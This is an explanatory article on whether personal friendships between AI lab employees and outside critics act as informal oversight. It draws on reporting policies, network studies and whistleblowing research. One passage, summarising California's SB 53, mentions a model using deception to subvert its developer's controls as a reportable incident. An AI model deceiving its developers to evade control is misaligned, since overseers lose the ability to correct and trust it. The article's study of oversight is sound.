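# Personal ties between AI lab staff and outside critics as an informal form of oversight

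## The informal channel and the formal ones beside it

Some people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are personally close to critics of how they do it. They have studied or worked together, they share houses, and some are couples. So an employee who is worried about something inside a company may tell a friend outside before any manager or government office hears of it, and no rule governs what the friend does next. Companies and governments have also set up official procedures for reporting such worries to people with a duty to deal with them. Private conversations matter as oversight only if they pass on information that the official procedures miss or pick up later, without impairing the judgement of the employee or the friend.

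### Labs, insiders and critics

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Lawmakers identify these labs by the computing power used in training, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the model-testing organisation METR, gives the thresholds. California's law SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with stricter rules for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all fall under these rules.

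An insider is a current employee, contractor or director of an AI lab who knows things about it that the public does not. An outside critic is someone the lab does not employ who questions its safety practices publicly or professionally, such as a researcher, a campaigner, a journalist, or an evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities. An insider who resigns and speaks up becomes an outside critic but usually keeps the same friends.

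A personal tie is a relationship that exists apart from any duty to report, such as friendship, family, shared housing, past employment or past supervision. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, asks its grantmakers to disclose very similar ties, including those to romantic partners, former employers and mentors, because they might bias a grant. Sociologists call a close and frequent relationship a strong tie and a distant or occasional one a weak tie. A broker is a person who connects two groups that otherwise have few links.

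### Why the two groups overlap

For years, only a very small community worried about AI escaping human control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces much of this worry to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute some 25 years ago. The AI professor David Krueger told the magazine that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Some of the people who took it seriously went to work at the labs, others at non-profits that study or test the labs' models, and many had met before they ended up on different sides.

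They also live near one another. Much of the field sits in London or in Berkeley and San Francisco, which are 13 miles apart. According to Transformer, one would be "hard-pressed" to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or in a frontier lab. That is a journalist's impression, and a loose one, since a friend at the next desk would satisfy it. (Network studies, which come later, give something closer to a measurement.)

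Money and employment also connect the labs and their critics. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, spread over non-profits, universities and individual researchers. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so even this critique of the field's closeness comes from within the field. The safety movement's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Paul Christiano, who started the organisation from which METR grew, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such movement between an industry and its regulators is known as the revolving door.

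The best-documented early example comes from a funder's own website, where Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Under "Relationship disclosures", the funder said that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder also expected that a shared city and "some informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate. Personal ties were therefore already both a source of information and a conflict of interest in 2017.

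### The official routes

A formal channel has a named recipient and rules, while in an informal channel, information passes through personal ties, with no rules about who must tell, listen or act.

The most detailed public document from a lab on formal channels is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that presses labs to publish such policies, rates it the most comprehensive among frontier companies, so it is closer to the best case than to the typical one. Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though it had named three internal channels and planned to publish more.

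Labs also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one.

| Formal channel | Who may speak | Who must listen | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting line | At OpenAI, all employees, interns and contractors, anonymously if they wish | The Compliance team, with subject experts | Disagreement with a decision that the proper people made; worries too vague to write up |
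| Board | Executives; at OpenAI, also staff whose concern Compliance passes up | The directors, or their safety committee | Whatever nobody below passes up |
| Published safety framework and incident report | The company, never the individual employee | The European AI Office for both; California's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Events below the reporting threshold; how staff apply the framework's looser phrases |
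| Outside evaluator | Lab staff who supply the model and documents | The evaluator, and then the lab | Anything beyond the access the lab grants |
| Regulator | In California, risk staff on catastrophic dangers and any employee on breaches of the law | The state Attorney General or federal authorities | Lawful conduct that seems reckless but poses no danger anyone can yet specify |

The last column needs some defence, starting with the internal line. OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, gives it to an investigator who interviews people, and normally sends an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right decision-makers had sufficient information. It may then refer the matter to senior leadership or the board's safety committee,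 or conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. OpenAI explicitly tells staff that this is not a formal investigation. That is reasonable, because no investigator can settle a dispute about how dangerous next year's model will be. But the procedure offers rather little to an employee who believes that the right people, fully informed, are making a terrible decision.

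Other labs' written policies look no stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scores single items as high as 10, gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores predate OpenAI's January 2026 revision of its policy.

Hospitals have had reporting lines for longer, and their experience supports the same conclusion. In *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that staff often saw formal channels as cumbersome and unreliable. Complex concerns were a problem because someone first had to turn them into legally verifiable documents, and formal procedures could stifle less concrete concerns. Most of the studies were qualitative and eight came from the United Kingdom, so they are better evidence that these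 problems occur than of how common they are.

Incident reports have a different gap, since many near misses would not have to be reported. Under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, a developer must report within 15 days if a loss of control causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises, if unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leads to death or injury, or if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, except during a test designed to provoke such deception. Outside evaluators get more access, and the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release, but signatories may skip the outside evaluation when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

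In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected when a young field is held to the standards of older ones. The wording of the frameworks is more telling, because companies qualify their commitments on the most important decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". An outside reader cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise worded this way, though someone who was in the meeting where the decision was made might be able to.

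### Three things a tie might carry

Suppose a cook has dinner with an old friend who writes about restaurants. The cook might say that the fridge failed on Saturday and the kitchen served the chicken anyway. This is a warning about a specific event, which an inspector could check. Or she might say that the owner has stopped caring about hygiene since he opened a second branch. This is a concern, a judgement about direction or culture that may be correct yet give an inspector nothing to look for. The friend may also pick up how the kitchen really works, such as that someone fills in the whole week's temperature log on Sunday night, or how the cook can tell at a glance that a delivery will not last until Tuesday. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often could not write down fully.

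In a lab, a warning might be that a team skipped a test its safety framework requires. A concern is less specific, like the one Jacob Coxon voiced when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately", as Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Two senior colleagues who had stayed at the company publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios's editors still told readers that statements this vague were impossible to validate, a weakness that concerns have however many people share them.

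Tacit knowledge is harder to illustrate, because writing it down makes it partly explicit. A former OpenAI employee gave a close example when he described the company's review of research papers to Transformer. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that staff who expected trouble avoided starting certain projects. No rule forbade those projects, so an auditor reading the rules would find nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that weighing safety concerns "can be a high context endeavor", and gives this as its reason for preferring ordinary discussion to the hotline. An employee might turn to a friend who already has the context for the same reason.

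A conversation between a lab insider and an outside critic may count as whistleblowing. Social scientists widely accept a definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* restates. Under it, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people or organisations that may be able to effect action. For AI it makes sense to include suspected danger as well as suspected wrongdoing, because a lab's work can frighten its staff even when the lab follows every rule. Whether a disclosure fits this definition depends on whether the listener may be able to act on it. An insider who describes a skipped test to a friend at an evaluation group may well be blowing the whistle. One who tells a sister with no connection to the field is using her as a confidant, someone an insider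 consults privately before or instead of making a report.

Private talk also favours outsiders who have friends at the lab. Sharing non-public company information with only some outsiders is called selective disclosure, a familiar problem in finance. Some staff may have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company and are often a condition of severance pay or equity.

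### Learning, judging, changing

Oversight, as it applies to personal ties, has three steps: someone learns what is going on, someone judges it, and something changes as a result.

The division follows a standard account of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines an actor as accountable to a forum (a parliament, a court, a journalist) when the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, he argues, there is only "non-committal provision of information". The actor must also feel obliged to give the account. A frank talk between friends does not meet this definition, since the lab has explained nothing and probably does not know that the talk took place. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later summary, allows the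 obligation to be "formal, moral or practical", which might cover an insider who feels she owes a friend the truth, though she would still be accounting for her employer's conduct more than her own.

Bovens's account, however, doesn't require the forum to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes mismanagement and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. A critic with no power over a lab could matter in the same way, by passing what he hears to a director, a legislator or the public.

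Each step needs its own evidence, because one can succeed without the next. A critic may hear about a skipped test and not believe it, or believe it and keep quiet to protect the friend who told him, or publish it and see nothing change. Friendship can also help one step and hinder another. People tell more to a friendly monitor, an overseer they trust not to act harshly on what they tell him, but his friendliness may also lead him to judge them more gently. This becomes capture if he comes to serve their interests or to see the matter as they do.

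### Conversations that leave no record

Friends rarely write down their private conversations, and an insider who has broken a confidentiality rule has good reason not to. The known cases ended in a resignation, a lawsuit, a news story or a voluntary disclosure, so they are a biased sample.

The bias can be large. If 10 of 100 private conversations about safety lead a lab to change something, the true success rate is 10%. If people like to tell success stories, 5 of those 10 might become public, but only 3 of the other 90. An observer would then see eight cases and a success rate of 63%. If instead only frustrated people go public, the observer would see no successes. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI labs, so counting known cases cannot show how often private conversations work.

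Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe arguments inside the two companies over whether to release their newest models, or to train new ones at all. These worries plainly reached an outsider without going through a hotline. Readers can't tell from the article whether friendship played any part, and the anonymity that protects the sources also hides their personal ties.

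The formal channels are nearly as opaque as the informal one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that when OpenAI first published its reporting policy, it had not committed to releasing figures on how often staff use the internal channels or how cases end. The procedures OpenAI set out in January 2026 don't include that commitment either. A fair comparison would need the number of concerns raised through each channel and the number that led to a change, and no one has published both figures for either channel.

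## Who knows whom, and how likely a concern is to get out

Researchers have used public job histories and author lists to count some of the relationships that make private conversations between lab staff and their critics possible. Nobody counts the conversations themselves. The records don't show whether people are friends, so the counts need some interpretation.

### Former colleagues

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped the jobs, research collaborations and investments that link about 60 named people and 40 organisations in frontier AI. OpenAI is at the centre of the map because it has gained and lost more of these people than any other organisation. Several of its leading researchers came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and at least eight senior staff left OpenAI around the start of 2021 to found Anthropic. Three researchers who had left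 OpenAI for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, returned together in January 2026.

Moves like these leave former colleagues both inside and outside a company. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) pointed out that someone who changes jobs creates a link between the old workplace and the new one. He argued that in a small profession, enough moves produce a network of acquaintances through which news and ideas travel easily. Frontier AI looks like a good example. Fletcher and Khan also found that safety-minded staff tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or return. If that is right, the people still at OpenAI who worry most about safety probably have many former teammates elsewhere.

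The map is much weaker evidence about ties to outside critics. Fletcher and Khan chose people with key leadership roles, and most of those who left one lab went to another. The map therefore shows that senior insiders at different labs know each other, but not whether a junior engineer knows anyone at a campaign group or an evaluator. A rival's employee can be a critic too. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, said after leaving in 2024 that the company's safety culture had not kept pace with its products, and he then joined Anthropic. But an insider might hesitate to tell much to a critic who works for a competitor.

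### Co-authors

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, covering 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the collection, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high when an institution's partners are themselves well connected. So the labs publish a lot, but disproportionately with their own staff.

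Most of the people who connect the network have had more than one employer. Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the total, but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. (Both figures can be true only if most authors score zero, which is likely, because someone with a single paper never lies on such a chain.) Most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, so they had time to build contacts in both places.

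The students picked the papers by hand, from landmark works and expert reading lists, and asked readers to find faults. One reader noted that MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow mentors from labs and universities. The students acknowledged that participants may list their university as their affiliation even when they did the work elsewhere. Universities might therefore look more central than they are. The finding about brokers seems more reliable, because the students report that it holds whatever cut-off they use.

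Job moves and joint papers are best treated as a guide to where personal ties are likely, with errors in both directions. The students' formula allows for some of this error by giving each pair of co-authors a link of 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of people on the paper. Two people who write a paper alone get a link of 1, while any two people on a 17-person paper get a link of 1/4. This is sensible, because people on a long author list may never have spoken. Similarly, two former employees of the same lab may have worked on different floors. The records also miss many friendships, since housemates, couples and old university friends don't appear in a co-authorship network unless they publish together.

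### Close friends and acquaintances

Many of the ties that these records do pick up are probably weak, but Granovetter argued that weak ties can be useful for passing on important information. He defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they do for each other.

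Suppose Ana, who works at a lab, is close to both Ben and Chloe. Ben and Chloe will probably meet through her, and since close friends tend to be alike, they will probably get on. Ana and Ben are then connected through Chloe as well as directly. Granovetter called a tie a bridge if it is the only route between two parts of a network. He argued that bridges are almost always weak ties, because strong ties tend to create other routes in this way.

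This affects how far news can travel. If Ana tells all her close friends a rumour and they do the same, many of them will hear it two or three times, and it may never leave their circle. If she tells acquaintances instead, it will reach more people and more distant ones.

Granovetter's evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently found a job through someone they knew. Of 54 people, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Many of the contacts were former colleagues or old college friends. In 84% of cases, news of the job came directly from the employer or through one intermediary.

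People have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances could supply most of the tips even if each one were less helpful. Granovetter credited this objection to a colleague and could not rule it out, because he had no data on how many acquaintances people had.

In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied whether its suggestions of new contacts favoured strong or weak ties. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years. Weaker ties generally led to more job moves. When the researchers measured strength by the number of mutual contacts, moderately weak ties worked best, and ties between people with no mutual contacts were less useful. When they measured it by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties worked best. Weak ties also helped more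 in highly digital industries, which presumably include AI.

The researchers did not observe conversations. They inferred that a tie had led to a job when someone joined a company where an existing contact already worked, subject to minimum waiting periods. More importantly, mentioning a vacancy is harmless, while an insider who describes a skipped safety test may be risking her job and will want to know the listener well. The most likely route for a warning may therefore be that the insider tells a close friend, and the friend, who has less to lose, tells an acquaintance in a position to act. Neither study tested this with confidential information.

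Brokers matter most at the second stage. Granovetter reasoned that a person can link two otherwise separate groups only if all of that person's ties to at least one of them are weak. If the person had close friends in both, the groups would start to mix. A broker between a lab and its critics will therefore be only an acquaintance to one side, so either the insiders will tell the broker less or the critics will have less reason to believe what the broker says. Where close ties do connect the two sides, as when a funder's director shared a house with OpenAI researchers, they are better described as one circle. News moves fast within that circle but may not spread beyond it.

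### Critics with few friends inside

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the circle nearest the labs as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, whose members work in industry, academia and policy. It examines how the community recruits and persuades through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. The typical member it describes is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about AI as a threat to humanity, takes a job building language models and keeps following the same forums in the evenings. Such a person could easily have friends among the labs' critics without having written a paper with them. The study doesn't count friendships, but it explains how people could form them before choosing different employers.

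It also largely leaves out AI ethics, the researchers and campaigners who concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. People often describe them as opponents of the safety community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the two fields. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, labelled them by keyword and linked authors who had at least two papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, roughly 46 people. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, that share fell to zero.

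Most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors and has little to do with a quarrel between two camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths. The top 1%'s share fell to zero in the shuffled network as well. Even after the removal, the top 5% carried 81.8% of the paths in the real network, so other bridges remained. The labels are also rough, since about half of the authors had work that matched keywords from both fields.

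A less striking but better piece of evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The gap is real but modest. It concerns joint papers between two research fields, so it is at most indirect evidence that an ethics researcher is less likely to know someone at a lab.

The labs' choice of research topics also makes some of these ties less likely. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. They found that by early 2025 only the academics were still giving attention to ethics and bias. An academic who works on discrimination by language models will therefore struggle to find someone at a lab to write a paper or share a conference panel with, and friendships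 often begin that way.

Some of the barriers are deliberate. Transformer reported that even professional safety researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing technical safety work. This may well keep the discussion good, but it also means that a capable critic from another field starts with no one to vouch for her.

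Labour groups' ties to lab staff are harder to judge, because none of these studies looked for such groups. A union organiser is unlikely to appear on a conference paper or in a map of AI executives, but she may know people who label training data or moderate content. Those who do this work as a lab's contractors are insiders too. They could tell her about pay, working conditions and what the company asks them to approve, but they would rarely know the result of a test for dangerous abilities. Critics who live far from the labs, in Nairobi or Jakarta for example, do not run into lab staff at parties in London or Berkeley.

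How likely a concern is to get out through personal ties therefore depends on its subject as well as on who holds it. An insider who fears that a model could escape its developers' control probably has sympathetic friends outside the company, but one who thinks the company is mistreating its data workers may have to contact a stranger.

### The chance that word gets out

A short calculation shows how much depends on the number of insiders who know about a problem. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let n be the number of insiders who know, k the number of outside critics each of them knows personally, and p the chance that an insider tells any given one of those critics. If every such chance is independent of the others, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself nk times. The probability that at least one critic hears is

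1 − (1 − p)^(nk)

If 20 insiders know of a concern and each has two ties to outside critics, with a 2% chance of telling per tie, there are 40 opportunities for word to get out and the probability that it does is about 55%. If only three insiders know, there are six opportunities and the probability is about 11%.

Assuming independence probably overstates the chance that a concern gets out, because people on the same team may hear the same talk from a lawyer or feel the same loyalty to a manager, and then all keep quiet together. Suppose that half the time nobody talks whatever happens, and that otherwise the chance per tie is 4%. The average is still 2%, but with 20 insiders who have two ties each, the probability that word gets out falls to about 40%. The table compares this with the independent case for several values of p, again with two ties per insider.

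| Insiders who know | Independent, p = 0.5% | Independent, p = 2% | Independent, p = 5% | Shared silence half the time, otherwise p = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 18% | 55% | 87% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Nobody knows which column is closest to life at a lab. With 20 insiders, the probability ranges from 18% to 87% depending on an unmeasured number, so the 55% should not be treated as an estimate. The pattern down each column is more reliable. Large groups have trouble keeping secrets unless something silences everyone at once. In that case, extra people stop helping, and the probability in the last column never exceeds 50%, however many insiders there are. For a team of three, shared silence makes almost no difference because the team had so few chances to talk anyway.

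Insiders may also decide once whether to talk at all, rather than deciding separately for each friend. If each of the 20 has a 2% chance of talking to anyone, the probability that the concern gets out drops from 55% to 33%, and having a second friend outside doesn't raise it.

The same formula quantifies the argument about weak ties. Twenty acquaintances with a 0.2% chance each give a concern about the same overall chance of getting out as two close friends with a 2% chance each. Whether friends or acquaintances matter more therefore depends on how quickly candour falls as relationships become more distant. Evidence about job vacancies is a poor guide to that.

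The co-authorship network suggests that ties are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If two of the 20 insiders were brokers who knew 20 critics each, and the other 18 knew none, there would still be 40 ties, and the probability would still be 55% if all 20 people learned of a problem. But if a manager picked three of them at random for a closed project, there would be a 72% chance that the team included neither broker. In that case, no critic could hear about the problem directly from a friend, however willing the team was to talk.

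The informal channel is therefore weakest for small, closed projects. When a lab limits a project to a handful of people, it reduces n, in addition to any effect its confidentiality rules have on p. The lab may have good reasons, such as protecting a model from theft, but it is also likely to restrict knowledge of its most advanced work, which outsiders might most want to be warned about.

Critics with many friends at a lab can read too much into hearing nothing when few people there would know about a problem. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a project has a serious safety problem, and that each person who would know about it has two ties to critics, with an independent 2% chance of telling per tie. If 100 people would know, silence should lower the 10% to about 0.2%. If only three would know, silence should lower it to about 9%.

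## Why insiders report, confide or stay silent

The calculations above used a fixed probability that an insider tells a critic. In practice, that probability depends on whether the insider notices a problem, judges it serious and chooses someone to tell, and on whether she tries someone else if that person does nothing. Researchers have studied each of these steps among whistleblowers in other industries, but they have mostly tracked official reports and paid little attention to private talks with friends.

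### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, wanted to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and used interviews and news reports to record dozens of facts about each. Where the facts were unclear, they gave a range whose lower end counts only the confirmed cases and whose upper end also counts all the unclear ones.

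| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| Moral motives played some part | At least 87% |
| A grudge played some part | At least 33% |
| Money played some part | 27% |
| The first report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went to someone outside | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
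| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Social costs were a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |

The lists contain only people who became well known, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that all of them reported successfully. This almost guarantees that most of their last reports went outside the organization, because a problem that a manager quietly fixes seldom makes the news. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably underrepresented in the sample too, because unnamed sources make poorer stories.

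The figures on deterrents need the most care because all 30 people in the sample spoke up, so anyone silenced by social pressure is missing. The sample can show that social pressure is common among people who report, but not how many reports it prevents.

### Noticing a problem and judging it

Employees often learn of wrongdoing by doing their jobs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7%.

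Many employees who see a bad practice every day stop noticing it, though. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped the US government recover money from drug companies. For 16 of the 22 insiders among them, the trigger was joining the company (ten people) or being promoted (six). People often move between AI labs, so newcomers may be well placed to notice what their colleagues take for granted. An outside friend's shock at something the insider thought was normal could have a similar effect, but that is a guess, as none of these studies looked for it.

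An insider who notices a practice must decide how bad it is. One of the drug company insiders said that his peers could live with "doing 60 in a 55 mph zone", while he was too ashamed to carry on. In that case there was at least a rule to judge the practice against. An AI lab employee may see a model released after less testing than she would like, with no rule on how much is enough. Beri and Baker expect many potential whistleblowers in AI to struggle to tell whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

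Such doubts are common elsewhere too. *Whistleblowing*, a report by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich on 1,000 callers to a British charity's advice line, describes people who had seen malpractice but were unsure whether or how to raise it. At this stage an insider needs a second opinion more than an investigation, and a knowledgeable friend is an obvious person to ask.

### Choosing a listener

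Most people nevertheless seem to start with their boss. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) analysed the charity's notes on 868 of those callers, all of whom had raised a concern at least once. Of these, 52% went first to their line manager and 22% to someone more senior. Of the 1,516 reports they made, 80.7% stayed inside the organisation.

Only 5% phoned the advice line before raising the matter with anyone. That figure understates how common early advice was, because the researchers excluded another 132 callers who intended to raise a concern but had not yet done so. Including them would bring the share to about 18%.

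More importantly, the study wasn't designed to find confidants. The researchers were interested in people who received a concern, so they put a chat with a colleague in a residual category and left it out of their main results. A nurse who had talked to her husband about the problem for a month before seeing her manager would appear in the data as having gone to her manager first. The finding that people start internally therefore doesn't rule out that most of them had already told a friend.

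Other samples suggest that people try internal routes early. Of the 22 drug company insiders, 18 tried them before going to court. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post urging labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a figure of three-quarters for recipients of SEC whistleblower awards. Beri and Baker's 50% is the outlier, perhaps because whistleblowers who go straight to a newspaper are more likely to become famous.

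There is little evidence from AI labs. AIWI, which also supports whistleblowers, collected public cases of insiders who spoke up and found that most raised the concern internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. Its collection has 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones, in which the insider went through a journalist. The number of anonymous cases has been growing much faster. This collection, too, includes only people whose concerns reached the public.

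A survey could include staff who told only a friend about a concern, or told nobody. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The survey includes questions that only a real employee should be able to answer. No results on whom AI lab staff would tell seem to have been published yet.

Private tips are also hard to spot afterwards. In 45% of the frauds that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Dyck and colleagues credited a newspaper with discovering a fraud only if its story mentioned no source, named or unnamed, but they admit that an employee could have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit. If an insider told a friend who then told a reporter, the press might well get the credit. Some of the 13% of frauds credited to the media could have begun this way,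 but the number is unknown.

### Escalating or giving up

One conversation with a manager is often not enough. Of the 868 British callers, 484 raised their concern at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. The others may have given up, solved the problem or carried on without phoning the charity again.

Those who raised their concern again tended to take it to someone more independent. On the second attempt, 33% went to higher management and only 14% to their line manager. Regulators and other outside bodies became more common later, but about 60% of third attempts were still internal. Beri and Baker found a similar shift from internal to external reporting. The agreement is useful because the two samples have nearly opposite biases. Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers who succeeded, while the other sample came from an advice line, which people have little reason to call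 if their reports have worked. But both samples largely leave out people whose first manager dealt with the problem, so they probably exaggerate how often concerns need to go beyond that manager.

When the British callers raised a concern, the most common result was that nothing happened. Only 16.1% thought their first attempt had led to a serious investigation, and 24.7% thought their second had. The drug company insiders did no better. Managers told four of them that the practice was legal. Another 12 had their complaints dismissed and were ordered to do as they were told. An insider who expects to be ignored or overruled may go to a friend simply because the friend will listen.

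Starting internally can also make it harder to stay anonymous later. Vandekerckhove and Phillips noticed that most people who used a compliance team or hotline had already spoken to a manager. Even if the hotline kept their names confidential, the manager could easily guess who had prompted the investigation. After OpenAI first published its policy, Transformer noted that the company's reporting channels ran through its legal team and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts.

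Insiders who persist can face severe consequences. Of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The drug company cases took 4.9 years on average, and by the end only 2 of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry. Thirteen of the 26 interviewees reported stress-related health problems, and six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Personal ties can support an insider through a long case, but the case can also damage those ties.

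### Loyalty to colleagues

Insiders also have friends at work, and a report may get one of them into trouble. Waytz, Dungan and Young argued in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013) that people who witness wrongdoing have to choose between fairness, which favours reporting it, and loyalty, which often favours silence.

In their first study, 83 people considered seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated how likely they would be to report the culprit on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 for a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. In a second study, 142 people first wrote short essays on why fairness mattered more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to report a friend than those who had written about loyalty (4.65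 against 3.96), but the essays made almost no difference when the culprit was a stranger.

Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, cite about 25 earlier experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, in which people consistently protected those close to them. All of that research took place in the United States, so they compared Americans with Japanese. Participants imagined seeing someone they knew commit a crime and then being questioned by a police officer. On a six-point scale of willingness to protect the culprit, Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, while Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15. Closeness mattered in both countries, but much less in Japan, so results from Americans may not apply to a lab with international staff.

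Most of this evidence consists of predictions about imaginary crimes. To get closer to real behaviour, Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to recall an occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Independent readers found fairness among the reasons in 44 of 61 accounts of reporting, but in only 4 of 74 accounts of keeping quiet. Loyalty appeared in 14 of the accounts of reporting and 36 of the accounts of keeping quiet. People may make their reasons sound better afterwards. In a final experiment, participants had a chance to report a seemingly real colleague for sloppy typing, and those who had written about fairness were harsher. But the colleague was a stranger, so the experiment did not test the effect of friendship.

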